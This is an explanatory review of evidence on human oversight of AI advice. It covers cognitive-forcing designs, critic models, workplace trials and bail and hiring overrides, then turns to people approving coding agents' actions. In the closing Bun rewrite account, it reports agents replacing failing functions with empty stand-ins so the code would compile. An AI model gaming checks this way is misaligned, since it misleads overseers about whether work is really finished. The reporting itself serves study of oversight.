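| Arrangement | All photographs | Photographs where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
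| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Participants forced to decide, wait or ask first | 57% | 27% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who were forced to think were right more than three times as often as those who weren't, but still far less often than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. The AI was right in 75% of photographs, and on those, people's accuracy appears from the figures to have fallen from about 72% to 67% when they were forced to think, which cancelled most of the gain. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had copied the AI every time.

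If people responded to each suggestion as they did here, forced thinking would improve accuracy only when the AI was wrong in more than about a fifth of cases. At an error rate of 5%, it would lower accuracy from about 69% to 65%. It could still be worthwhile where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

The experiment found no significant difference among deciding first, waiting and asking, so it does not support the common advice to decide before seeing the AI's answer. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions helped doctors when they came before the first hypothesis but did little afterwards. In Chengdu, however, the less experienced doctors still improved when they saw the list after committing to a diagnosis.

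People also tend to dislike designs that make them think. Buçinca's participants found the forced-thinking designs more complex, and those who trusted the AI more or liked the system better did worse when its suggestions were wrong. The designs helped most among people who enjoy demanding mental work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, reports that too much interruption can also reduce performance. A company that chooses an interface based on staff preference may therefore pick the one that leads staff to miss the most AI errors.

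### Making errors easier to see

A different approach is to make checking easier. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, and that explanations failed in earlier experiments because reading them took about as much effort as doing the task.

They tested this with 731 people in five experiments on mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route ran through a wall.

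In small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, on a 50-by-50 grid, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw the route. Solving a small maze is about as easy as checking someone else's route, but in a large maze it is much quicker to follow a line and see whether it crosses a wall than to find a route. Routes written out as "left, up, right" helped less, because people had to trace them onto the maze. Paying more for right answers also reduced overreliance, although a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference to radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment described earlier.

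These results fit the rule that quicker checks let a reviewer catch more errors for the same effort. But the mazes are an unusually favourable case, because every wrong answer came with visible proof that it was wrong. A mistaken diagnosis rarely comes with such proof, and a language model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. The approach suits tasks where software can point to evidence that a person can inspect, such as writing a financial summary that links each figure to the line it came from.

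### Using a second model as a checker

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained "critic" models to write comments on problems in other models' code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the critics' comments to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases. The critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. They also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless.

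The critics sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a reviewer to change correct code. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. The critic did most of the detection, and the contractors helped by rejecting false alarms, which is useful but different from catching errors the AI missed.

A newer trial applied the same idea to medicine. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 doctors trained in using AI to diagnose six written cases with or without a warning system. Both groups could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers planted clinically significant errors in three of the six. The warning system showed doctors how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests. It also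 showed an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each case, both based on the average rating from three language models of different families.

Doctors with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is about half the 14 points that doctors lost to planted errors in the 2025 trial, but the comparison is rough because the ChatGPT version and the participants were different. This trial does not separate the effect of the accuracy reminder from that of the colours. Because the score is an average over all six cases, it also does not show whether doctors rejected more wrong recommendations, relied more on right ones, or both.

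If three models can identify a bad recommendation, a hospital could have software withhold it or send it back for correction before any doctor sees it. The trial did not test this, so it does not show what the doctors added to the models. It did find that doctors use warnings about particular cases, which matters where a doctor has to make the decision anyway.

A second model may also be better at catching planted errors than natural ones. The researchers inserted the mistakes into ChatGPT's recommendations, so the other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. Natural errors often come from gaps or confusions that models share, as with the image classifiers that Steyvers and colleagues studied. If all the models misread the same rare disease, the wrong diagnosis would show a green light.

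### How planted errors differ from natural ones

Planted errors made up 20% to 50% of the advice in the studies above, far more than a good AI would get wrong. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a trial of a model called AMIE, cardiologists reported clinically significant invented information in 6.5% of its responses. Researchers plant errors because natural ones are too rare for a short experiment. At a rate of 6.5%, a doctor would have to judge about 46 cases to see three errors.

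A high error rate can make people look better or worse at correcting an AI. Participants who notice several mistakes may become more suspicious than they would be at work, where weeks can pass between errors. This would make experiments overstate how many errors people catch. But many participants use the system for less than an hour and get no feedback, so they have little chance to learn which kinds of cases it gets wrong.

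The mix of cases is artificial too. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), a Swedish reader study, used a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer, to examine how such a high share affects radiologists. Routine screening finds about five or six cancers per 1,000 women. A radiologist who expects cancer in half the cases has more reason to check an all-clear from the AI carefully than one who expects it in about one case in 200.

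Planted errors may also fall on easier cases than an AI's natural errors do. Natural errors tend to fall partly on cases that people also find hard, as the overlapping errors in the colorectal endoscopy data showed, but researchers can plant an error in a case that most people would get right alone. Buçinca's participants without AI did somewhat better on the photographs where the AI was wrong (49%) than on the whole set (42%), so her experiment gave people an unusually good chance to correct it. With natural errors, fewer reviewers would know the right answer even if they ignored the advice.

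Other features make planted errors harder to catch than natural ones. Qazi and colleagues made theirs clinically significant and consistent with an otherwise sound recommendation. The cardiologists often described the details AMIE made up as mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex. They usually noticed AMIE's made-up details, but the 6.5% figure comes from their own reports, so it leaves out any they missed. Researchers who plant errors have a complete list of them, so they can also count the ones that people miss.

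Some studies also overcount automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with breast-imaging residents, counted automation bias whenever a resident's answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion. Some residents would probably have chosen that answer anyway, as some doctors did in the Spanish consultations described earlier.

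## Randomised trials in real workplaces

Workplace trials test AI on real patients, customers and projects, so they are less artificial than laboratory experiments. In the best-known ones, staff with AI mostly did better than staff without it on at least one measure, though experienced programmers were slower with early-2025 tools. None of these trials had a group in which the AI worked alone, so they can show that people do better with AI than without it, but not synergy, which requires the combination to do better than either the person or the AI alone.

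### Splitting the reading of mammograms

The largest is MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, whose final results appear in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read each scan with a low score, and two read each scan with a high score.

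The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

| Measure | Two radiologists | AI with one or two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

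The researchers had planned to treat the new workflow as no worse than the old one if they could rule out a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers. The ratio of the new rate to the old one was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the workflow passed. The 12% fall could be due to chance. Earlier analyses had found 29% more cancers detected and 44% less reading work for radiologists, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The standard is two readings per scan, so a 44% cut leaves about 1.1, which means a single radiologist read most of the scans.

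The rise in sensitivity is hard to interpret because most of it came from extra detections at screening. The percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, but only 11 fewer cancers turned up between rounds (82 against 93). Some of the remaining 65 would probably have surfaced at a later screening, and some might never have harmed the patient. Even if interval cancers had stayed at 93, the extra detections would have raised sensitivity to 78%. Finding a cancer early can help a patient a great deal, but two years of follow-up cannot show how many of the extra detections helped patients.

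MASAI's results for AI in mammography are nevertheless more encouraging than those of the experiment in which wrong suggestions misled radiologists. Specificity did not fall, so the program's false marks did not increase needless recalls overall. One reason may be that the AI also decided how much human attention each scan got. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, dividing the cases helped more than showing people the AI's prediction. MASAI combined both uses in one group, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

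The trial compared radiologists who used AI with radiologists who didn't, so nobody knows how the AI would have done alone. Researchers could estimate this without changing anyone's care by running the AI on the control group's stored scans and comparing its results with later diagnoses. The estimate would somewhat understate the AI's accuracy, because a cancer that only the AI spotted would count as a false alarm until a doctor found it.

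### AI in place of a colleague

In MASAI, the program replaced most of the second readers. A field experiment at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, tested whether AI could replace a colleague in creative work. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026) reports that 791 employees spent a day in mid-2024 developing ideas for their own business units, such as new products or packaging. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair of one research specialist and one commercial specialist. Half of the individuals and half of the pairs received a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and an hour of training in using it. Experts rated the quality of each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing how it had been produced.

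| Arrangement | Average quality, compared with one person alone | Proposals rated in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One person | – | 5.8% |
| Two people | +0.24 standard deviations (about 6%) | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 standard deviations (about 10%) | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 standard deviations (about 10%) | 15.0% |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it, using half the staff time. Adding a second person to someone who already had AI barely changed average quality. Pairs with AI wrote the most top-rated proposals, which the researchers took as a sign that teamwork and AI reinforce each other. The evidence for this is weak, because these pairs' lead over pairs without AI could be due to chance, both in top-rated proposals and in average quality.

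The AI helped people produce ideas but may have made them worse at choosing among them. Everyone wrote five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time and people with AI about 37%, compared with 20% for a random pick. The ideas AI users picked were still better on average, because all five were better to begin with. The researchers suggest that the AI's agreeable feedback may have weakened people's judgment, or that people understand an idea less well when they did not work it out themselves. A company might do better still by having AI users write the ideas and colleagues without AI choose among them, though the researchers did not test this.

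Many participants kept more than three quarters of the AI's sentences almost word for word, while a smaller group kept none. Heavy copying does not prove that people stopped thinking, since it can follow a lot of careful prompting. But because of it, the study needed a comparison with proposals that GPT-4 wrote alone from the same briefs, rated by the same experts. Without that comparison, the company cannot know whether its staff improved the AI's work or passed it on.

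### Gains by experience

Call centres can easily measure output as the number of customer problems an agent resolves per hour. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced a chat assistant based on a language model. The assistant suggested replies and the agents decided what to send. Agents with access resolved 15% more problems per hour on average.

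The effect varied widely between agents. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the most experienced and skilled ones became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly. In an earlier version of the study, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) put the gain at 34% for novice and low-skilled agents. Novices can improve by following suggestions that an expert would have thought of anyway. Experts may sometimes follow a suggestion that is worse than their own answer, which would explain the small drop in quality, although the study does not establish this.

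This study was not a randomised trial. The company gave agents the assistant in stages, and the researchers compared the change in output among agents who had it with the change over the same months among those still waiting. Suppose agents with the assistant go from 2.0 to 2.6 problems an hour while the others go from 2.0 to 2.3. The estimated effect is the difference between the two rises, 0.3 problems an hour, or 15%. This estimate is right only if the first group would also have risen by 0.3 without the assistant. If managers started with teams full of new recruits, who improve quickly anyway, the estimate would be too high. Random assignment avoids this problem because only chance can then make the groups different. Thousands of agents joined at different dates, so the researchers could check for such patterns, but they could not rule out every reason managers might have had for the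 order they chose.

The researchers also found signs that agents learned from the assistant and improved their English, particularly agents outside the United States. According to businessdatasolutions' *Brynjolfsson, Li & Raymond — Generative AI at Work* (2026), a set of reading notes on the study, the learning showed even when the assistant was out of service. Bainbridge had feared the opposite, a loss of skill.

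Novices do not always gain the most. At Procter & Gamble, employees who seldom worked on new products gained 0.32 standard deviations from AI when working alone, while employees who regularly worked on them gained 0.43. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the results give no evidence that experts had less to gain. In customer service, the best agents already know how to solve many of the problems, so a tool can pass their solutions on, whereas nobody at Procter & Gamble had a ready answer to the company's long-standing problems.

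### Speed, and what people believe about it

In a 2025 trial, programmers worked more slowly when they could use AI, but believed it had made them faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues ran the trial for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers of large open-source programs, who had about five years of experience on their own program. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

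The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts also expected time savings, with economists predicting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

Developers who were allowed to use AI could also choose not to, so they should not have lost time if they could tell which tasks it would speed up. They lost time because they could not tell, so the second premise of the case for augmentation, that people know when the AI will fail, did not hold. The trial also used a better measure than most. It counted all the time a developer spent on a task, including making changes that other programmers requested when reviewing the code, so it included much of the work of checking and repairing what the AI wrote. Earlier studies counted lines of code or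 finished pieces of work, which can increase when an AI writes wordier code.

The 19% figure describes tools from the first half of 2025 and does not hold for current ones. METR started a second trial in August 2025, which grew to 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and published the results in February (METR, 2026). With AI, ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both differences could be due to chance, since the intervals run from 38% less to 9% more time for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second.

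METR considers the estimates unreliable and probably too low. By then many developers did not want to work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take them 20. Leaving out such tasks lowers the measured time saving. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to accept the rules. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and could no longer say how long any one task had taken.

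The first trial had some of the same problems. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI, and predicts that citing the result three months later would be a mistake.

Since then, the higher estimates have come from weaker methods:

- In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast and, depending on the question, made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates.
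- METR (2026) also had a language model read transcripts of seven staff members' work with a coding agent and estimate how long the tasks would have taken by hand. The savings ranged from 1.5 times to 13 times, which the researcher treats as a soft upper limit on the real gain.
- Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents more than double a researcher's output there. Colleagues at METR disagree with him.

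Programmers are very probably faster with today's tools than without them, but no trial gives a trustworthy figure for how much faster. Such a figure will be hard to get, because a trial needs people willing to do some of the work without AI, and those who gain most from AI are the least willing. Asking workers how much faster they are is easier, but in the 2025 trial their estimates were off by about 40 percentage points. Workers also do not always err in the same direction. At Procter & Gamble, people with AI wrote better proposals than people without it but were less likely to expect a place in the top tenth.

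### When the AI checks the person

At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, an AI tool looks for clinicians' mistakes, the reverse of what people who defend human oversight usually picture. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own, type their notes into a computer during the visit. The tool, AI Consult, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It reads the notes and shows a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which the officer can follow or ignore.

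Michigan Public (2026) reports that one officer, Njeri, credits the tool with getting her to notice an infant's heart defect. She heard the telltale whoosh through her stethoscope and referred the child, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), a study Penda carried out with OpenAI, covered nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics, according to Devex. It found that clinical officers with the AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, so more than four fifths of the errors remained. The gains depended on fitting the tool to the way officers worked and actively encouraging them to use it.

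A later trial measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, then followed more than 9,000 patients for 14 days. A panel of family doctors counted treatment failures, such as a patient returning with the same symptoms or needing emergency care. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not establish a benefit, though one is possible.

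Reviewers were more likely to judge the diagnosis, treatment plan and notes appropriate when the officer had the tool. Better decisions may not reduce the number of failures counted over two weeks, because most patients in primary care recover whatever the officer does. Failures were also so rare that the trial was too small to detect a reduction much smaller than half. Penda audits its officers regularly, so they may have had less room to improve than staff elsewhere.

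The most useful evidence on correction comes from 1,000 red alerts, in which the AI flagged something in the officer's notes as wrong or harmful. The expert panel rated 918 pieces of advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. It also judged whether the officer's decision to follow the advice or not was right.

| What the officer did | Cases | Experts found the decision justified |
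|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed part of it | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

When officers rejected the AI's advice, the experts sided with them in only 8% of cases. A pair of human and AI does better than the AI alone only if more than half of the human's rejections are right. The officers trusted the AI too little, whereas the doctors in the planted-error experiments trusted it too much. Both findings would make sense if people do not adjust their trust much to the quality of the advice.

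These cases are weak evidence of what the AI would do by itself. The researchers looked only at red alerts, so the sample leaves out errors that the AI marked green. The AI also saw only what the officer had typed. An officer may have ignored an alert for a good reason, based on the patient's appearance or history, without writing it down. The panel would then have called a sound decision unjustified.

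Having an AI check a person's work is also much cheaper than having a person check an AI's. The language model cost about four cents per patient, and the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the model cost, although the clinics also had to pay to build and run the tool. The case for a second reader is therefore strongest when the AI is the second reader, because under the cost rule set out earlier, a check that cheap is worth making even if it rarely changes anything, provided that false alarms do little harm.

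### What the trials measured

The five main studies measured different things, so their results do not add up to a single estimate of how much AI helps.

| Study | What was assigned at random | AI tested | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening (MASAI) | Women | Transpara 1.7.0 | Cancers that surfaced after screening |
| Procter & Gamble | Employees | GPT-4 | Quality, as experts rated it |
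| Customer support | Nothing; the company chose the order | A model based on GPT-3 | Problems resolved per hour |
| METR, 2025 | Tasks | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Time per task, including fixes after review |
| Penda Health, 2026 | Clinical officers | GPT-4o | Treatment failures within 14 days |

Improvement on one measure does not guarantee improvement on another. Customer-support agents who resolve more problems per hour may give worse answers, and the best agents' answers were slightly worse. Penda's officers wrote better treatment plans, but their patients did not measurably do better. MASAI comes closest to measuring everything that matters, since it recorded missed cancers, needless recalls and the radiologists' workload, but it did not separate cases in which a radiologist corrected the program from those in which the program corrected the radiologist. Only the review of Penda's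 alerts examined individual disagreements, and it covered one kind of alert at one company.

Every AI in the table is also much weaker than the models of late 2026, so the trials probably understate the gain over humans working without AI. The lack of an AI-only group is also a more serious problem, because a stronger AI working alone is harder for a worker using AI to outperform.

Some of these trials could easily have included an AI-only group. Procter & Gamble's experts could have rated GPT-4's own proposals along with the rest. METR could also have given each task to an AI agent and had reviewers judge the code. Penda could not have included such a group, because its AI needs an officer to examine the patient.

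## Records of people overruling and approving AI at work

Records from workplaces cover far more decisions than most experiments, and they show people handling AI errors both well and badly. Child welfare staff followed wrong risk scores less often than right ones. Most bail judges did worse than the algorithm they overruled, and hiring managers who more often overruled a test made worse hires. People who supervise AI agents approve nearly every action the agents ask to take.

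### Wrong scores in child welfare

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical tool that uses public records, such as past welfare cases and criminal history, to show a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child will have to leave home reaches 18, the tool marks the investigation as "mandatory", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

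After the launch, staff found that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so some workers had seen wrong scores. Researchers could not ethically have shown workers wrong scores on purpose. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated each score from corrected inputs and compared it with the score the worker had seen. Most scores were the same or close, but some calls had a mandatory flag they should not have had, and others lacked one they should have had.

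Workers did respond to the tool. When a call's recalculated score made an investigation mandatory, they investigated 58% of the time before the launch and 71% after it. But they investigated only 57% of calls wrongly flagged for mandatory investigation, compared with 66% of all flagged calls.

Workers were better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among calls scored 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the underrated group and 15% of the others, which suggests the extra investigations were worthwhile. Outside the highest risk band, workers investigated overrated calls about as often as correctly rated ones.

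Workers had information the tool lacked. They had heard the call or read its details, and they could open the county's data system, where the records behind the false zeros were still correct. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired after the launch would do as well.

The study has several limits. A "correct" score is the one the tool would have given with the right inputs, and that score can still be wrong about the family. Workers may have followed wrong scores less often without noticing any error, because anyone who judges a call partly on its own merits will agree more often with an accurate score than with a faulty one. The fault was also easy to make up for, because workers could see the correct records on another screen. When an AI draws the wrong conclusion from the right data, workers have no such record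 to check it against.

De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that the episode shows the risks of full automation. An automated system would have acted on every wrong score, but software that compared the tool's live inputs with the stored records could also have revealed the fault, probably at a much lower cost than having a person review each call.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Bail judges do much worse at overruling an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention before trial. Judges overruled it in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention, or 18% overall. The law let judges consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning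 a missed court date or a new arrest, so the researchers knew what the judges were supposed to predict.

Comparing judges with the algorithm is difficult because nobody sees the outcome of every decision. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so if a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether the judge was right. Looking only at released defendants would be misleading because the judges chose whom to release.

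The researchers got around this in three steps:

1. Judges work rotating shifts, so which judge a defendant gets is close to random, and each judge sees a similar mix of people. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given risk score. The misconduct rate among the people they release is therefore close to the rate for that whole group. To estimate the rate if every judge released everyone, the researchers drew a line through the judges' release and misconduct rates and extended it to 100% release.
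2. They repeated this for many risk scores, which gave the misconduct rate the algorithm would have had at each level of release.
3. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so a lenient judge did not look worse just for releasing more people.

On average, the misconduct rate among defendants the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and an estimated 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, although the 69% estimate has a wide margin of error. The researchers estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct if the judges had released everyone. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct. Releasing everyone would therefore have lowered the misconduct rate, though not the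 number of offences.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, so some pairs of a judge and an algorithm achieved synergy. Luck alone doesn't explain this, because judges who did well compared with the algorithm in the first half of their cases tended to do so in the second half too (the correlation was 0.64, adjusted for noise).

### What separates good overrides from bad ones

Better and worse judges overruled the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants, and they had similar demographics, politics and years of experience. The only trait that clearly distinguished them was a background in law enforcement. Judges with that background were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

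The two groups differed in how they used facts that the algorithm ignored. Judges usually made up their minds before the hearing, from a report that contained both the algorithm's inputs and other details, such as the exact charges and signs of mental illness. To test whether those other details helped, Angelova and colleagues built a model that imitated the judges' decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. The better judges outperformed this imitation, so they must have gained something from the other details. The worse judges did worse than their imitation, so the other details, or the way they used them, made their decisions worse.

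In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the worse judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. In their actual decisions, the worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little.

The worse judges were also swayed by unrelated events. After they heard a case in which someone had been arrested for a violent crime while awaiting trial, their release rate for other defendants fell by roughly 12 percentage points within two work periods. The better judges showed no such drop. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary by NBER, the US economics organisation that issued the study, includes a chart of the decline.

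The researchers put a judge in the worse group if they estimated at least a 90% chance that the judge underperformed the algorithm, and put everyone else in the better group. Some judges in the better group therefore probably underperformed it too. The comparison shows what the clearly weak judges did differently, but it is less reliable evidence about the few who beat the algorithm.

Outside pressure changes how often judges follow an algorithm without necessarily improving their decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, but misconduct rates barely changed. A recommendation can also make a decision easier to defend. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without recommendations.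 A recommendation of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, apparently because it changed the consequences judges could face for the decision rather than what they knew about the defendant.

### Managers who hire against a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) found a similar result for hiring managers. It studied 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test whose algorithm rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could hire against the rating. The median stay in these jobs was only 99 days, so the researchers used length of stay as their main measure of a good hire. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about a quarter.

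Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. If managers had made exceptions only when they had information the test missed, those who made more exceptions should have made better hires. Part of the data also recorded output per hour, and Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that the exceptions were more productive workers who left sooner.

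The researchers also looked at applicants whom managers had passed over and then hired in a later month. Green applicants who had been passed over for a red one stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants chosen first, and yellow applicants stayed about 12% longer. Green applicants who had been passed over for a yellow one stayed 4% longer than the yellow applicants chosen first, a difference that could be due to chance.

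The data contain hires but not offers. If a green applicant turned down an offer and the manager then hired a yellow one, the record wrongly shows an exception. The result held when the researchers kept only groups of applicants with at least as many greens as hires, where such false exceptions should be rarer. They warn that managers' judgement may be more useful for complex jobs. The managers also did not usually supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

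In all three settings, the decision itself determined which outcomes anyone could see.

| Setting | Outcome on record | Outcome missing | How the researchers coped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | Whether social workers opened a case after investigating | What an investigation would have found in calls that workers dismissed | Compared decisions with the recalculated score |
| Bail | Misconduct by defendants whom judges released | What detained defendants would have done | Used differences between judges who saw similar defendants |
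| Hiring | How long workers stayed | How rejected applicants would have done | Compared managers, and followed applicants whom they hired later |

An organisation that reviews only its own visible outcomes can therefore easily misjudge its staff's overrides. To judge them fairly, it could follow the algorithm's choice in a small random sample of the cases where staff disagree, provided a wrong choice would do little harm.

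### Approving what an agent does

An AI agent may ask a person for permission before steps such as running commands and editing files. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When Claude Code presents a plan for the whole task, users reject it 39% of the time.

Anthropic interprets the 97% as a sign that many users approve requests without reading them. It published the figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, so it had a reason to stress the weakness of human approval. Most commands are also harmless, so even careful users would approve most of them. A user who rejects a plan may only want the work done another way. The figures do not measure how many harmful commands users approve.

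Users' settings are stronger evidence that they find step-by-step approval tiresome. About 62% have at some point turned off permission requests or told the program to stop asking about a certain kind of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off.

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a report on an earlier Anthropic study. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Between these two groups, interruptions rose from about 5% to 9% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

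These users seem to have moved from checking each action to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. That may be a better use of their attention, but nobody has counted how many of their interruptions were justified. People who keep using an agent for 750 sessions may also have trusted it more from the start.

Most agents in business use have had much less freedom. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of people who build agents, found that in 68% of 86 deployed systems, the agent ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. A person can follow a run that short, which isn't possible when an agent works for days.

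### Checking a million lines of code

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner had AI agents rewrite Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from Zig into Rust. Zig programmers release memory by hand and sometimes get it wrong, and Sumner wanted Bun in Rust because its compiler rejects many such mistakes. Rewriting the 535,496 lines of Zig took 11 days, with one engineer supervising up to 64 copies of Claude at a time (Sumner 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). Sumner used an early version of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and he works at Anthropic, which owns Bun.

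The finished change added 1,009,272 lines. To read them all in 11 days, Sumner would have had to read more than one line per second, day and night. Other checks did most of the work:

- **Tests.** Bun already had a large set of tests, written in a language that did not depend on the one Bun itself used, so the same tests could run on the old and new versions. On one version of Linux, they made almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner accepted the rewrite only after every test passed on all six platforms, and confirmed by hand that the agents had not skipped any.
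- **The compiler.** At one stage, Rust's compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves and fixed.
- **Other agents.** Two copies of Claude reviewed each piece of work. They saw the change but not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong.

Sumner concentrated on fixing the process rather than individual errors. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448, and then watched the agents' output for problems. When he asked for code that would compile, for example, agents replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. He also read much of the code beside the original, but does not report how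 many errors he found that way.

The checks still missed some faults. Sumner lists 19 that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. In one case, an agent set a storage size to 64 as a temporary value and left a comment saying so. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the limit. Every test passed, but anyone who had read the comment would have known the work was unfinished.

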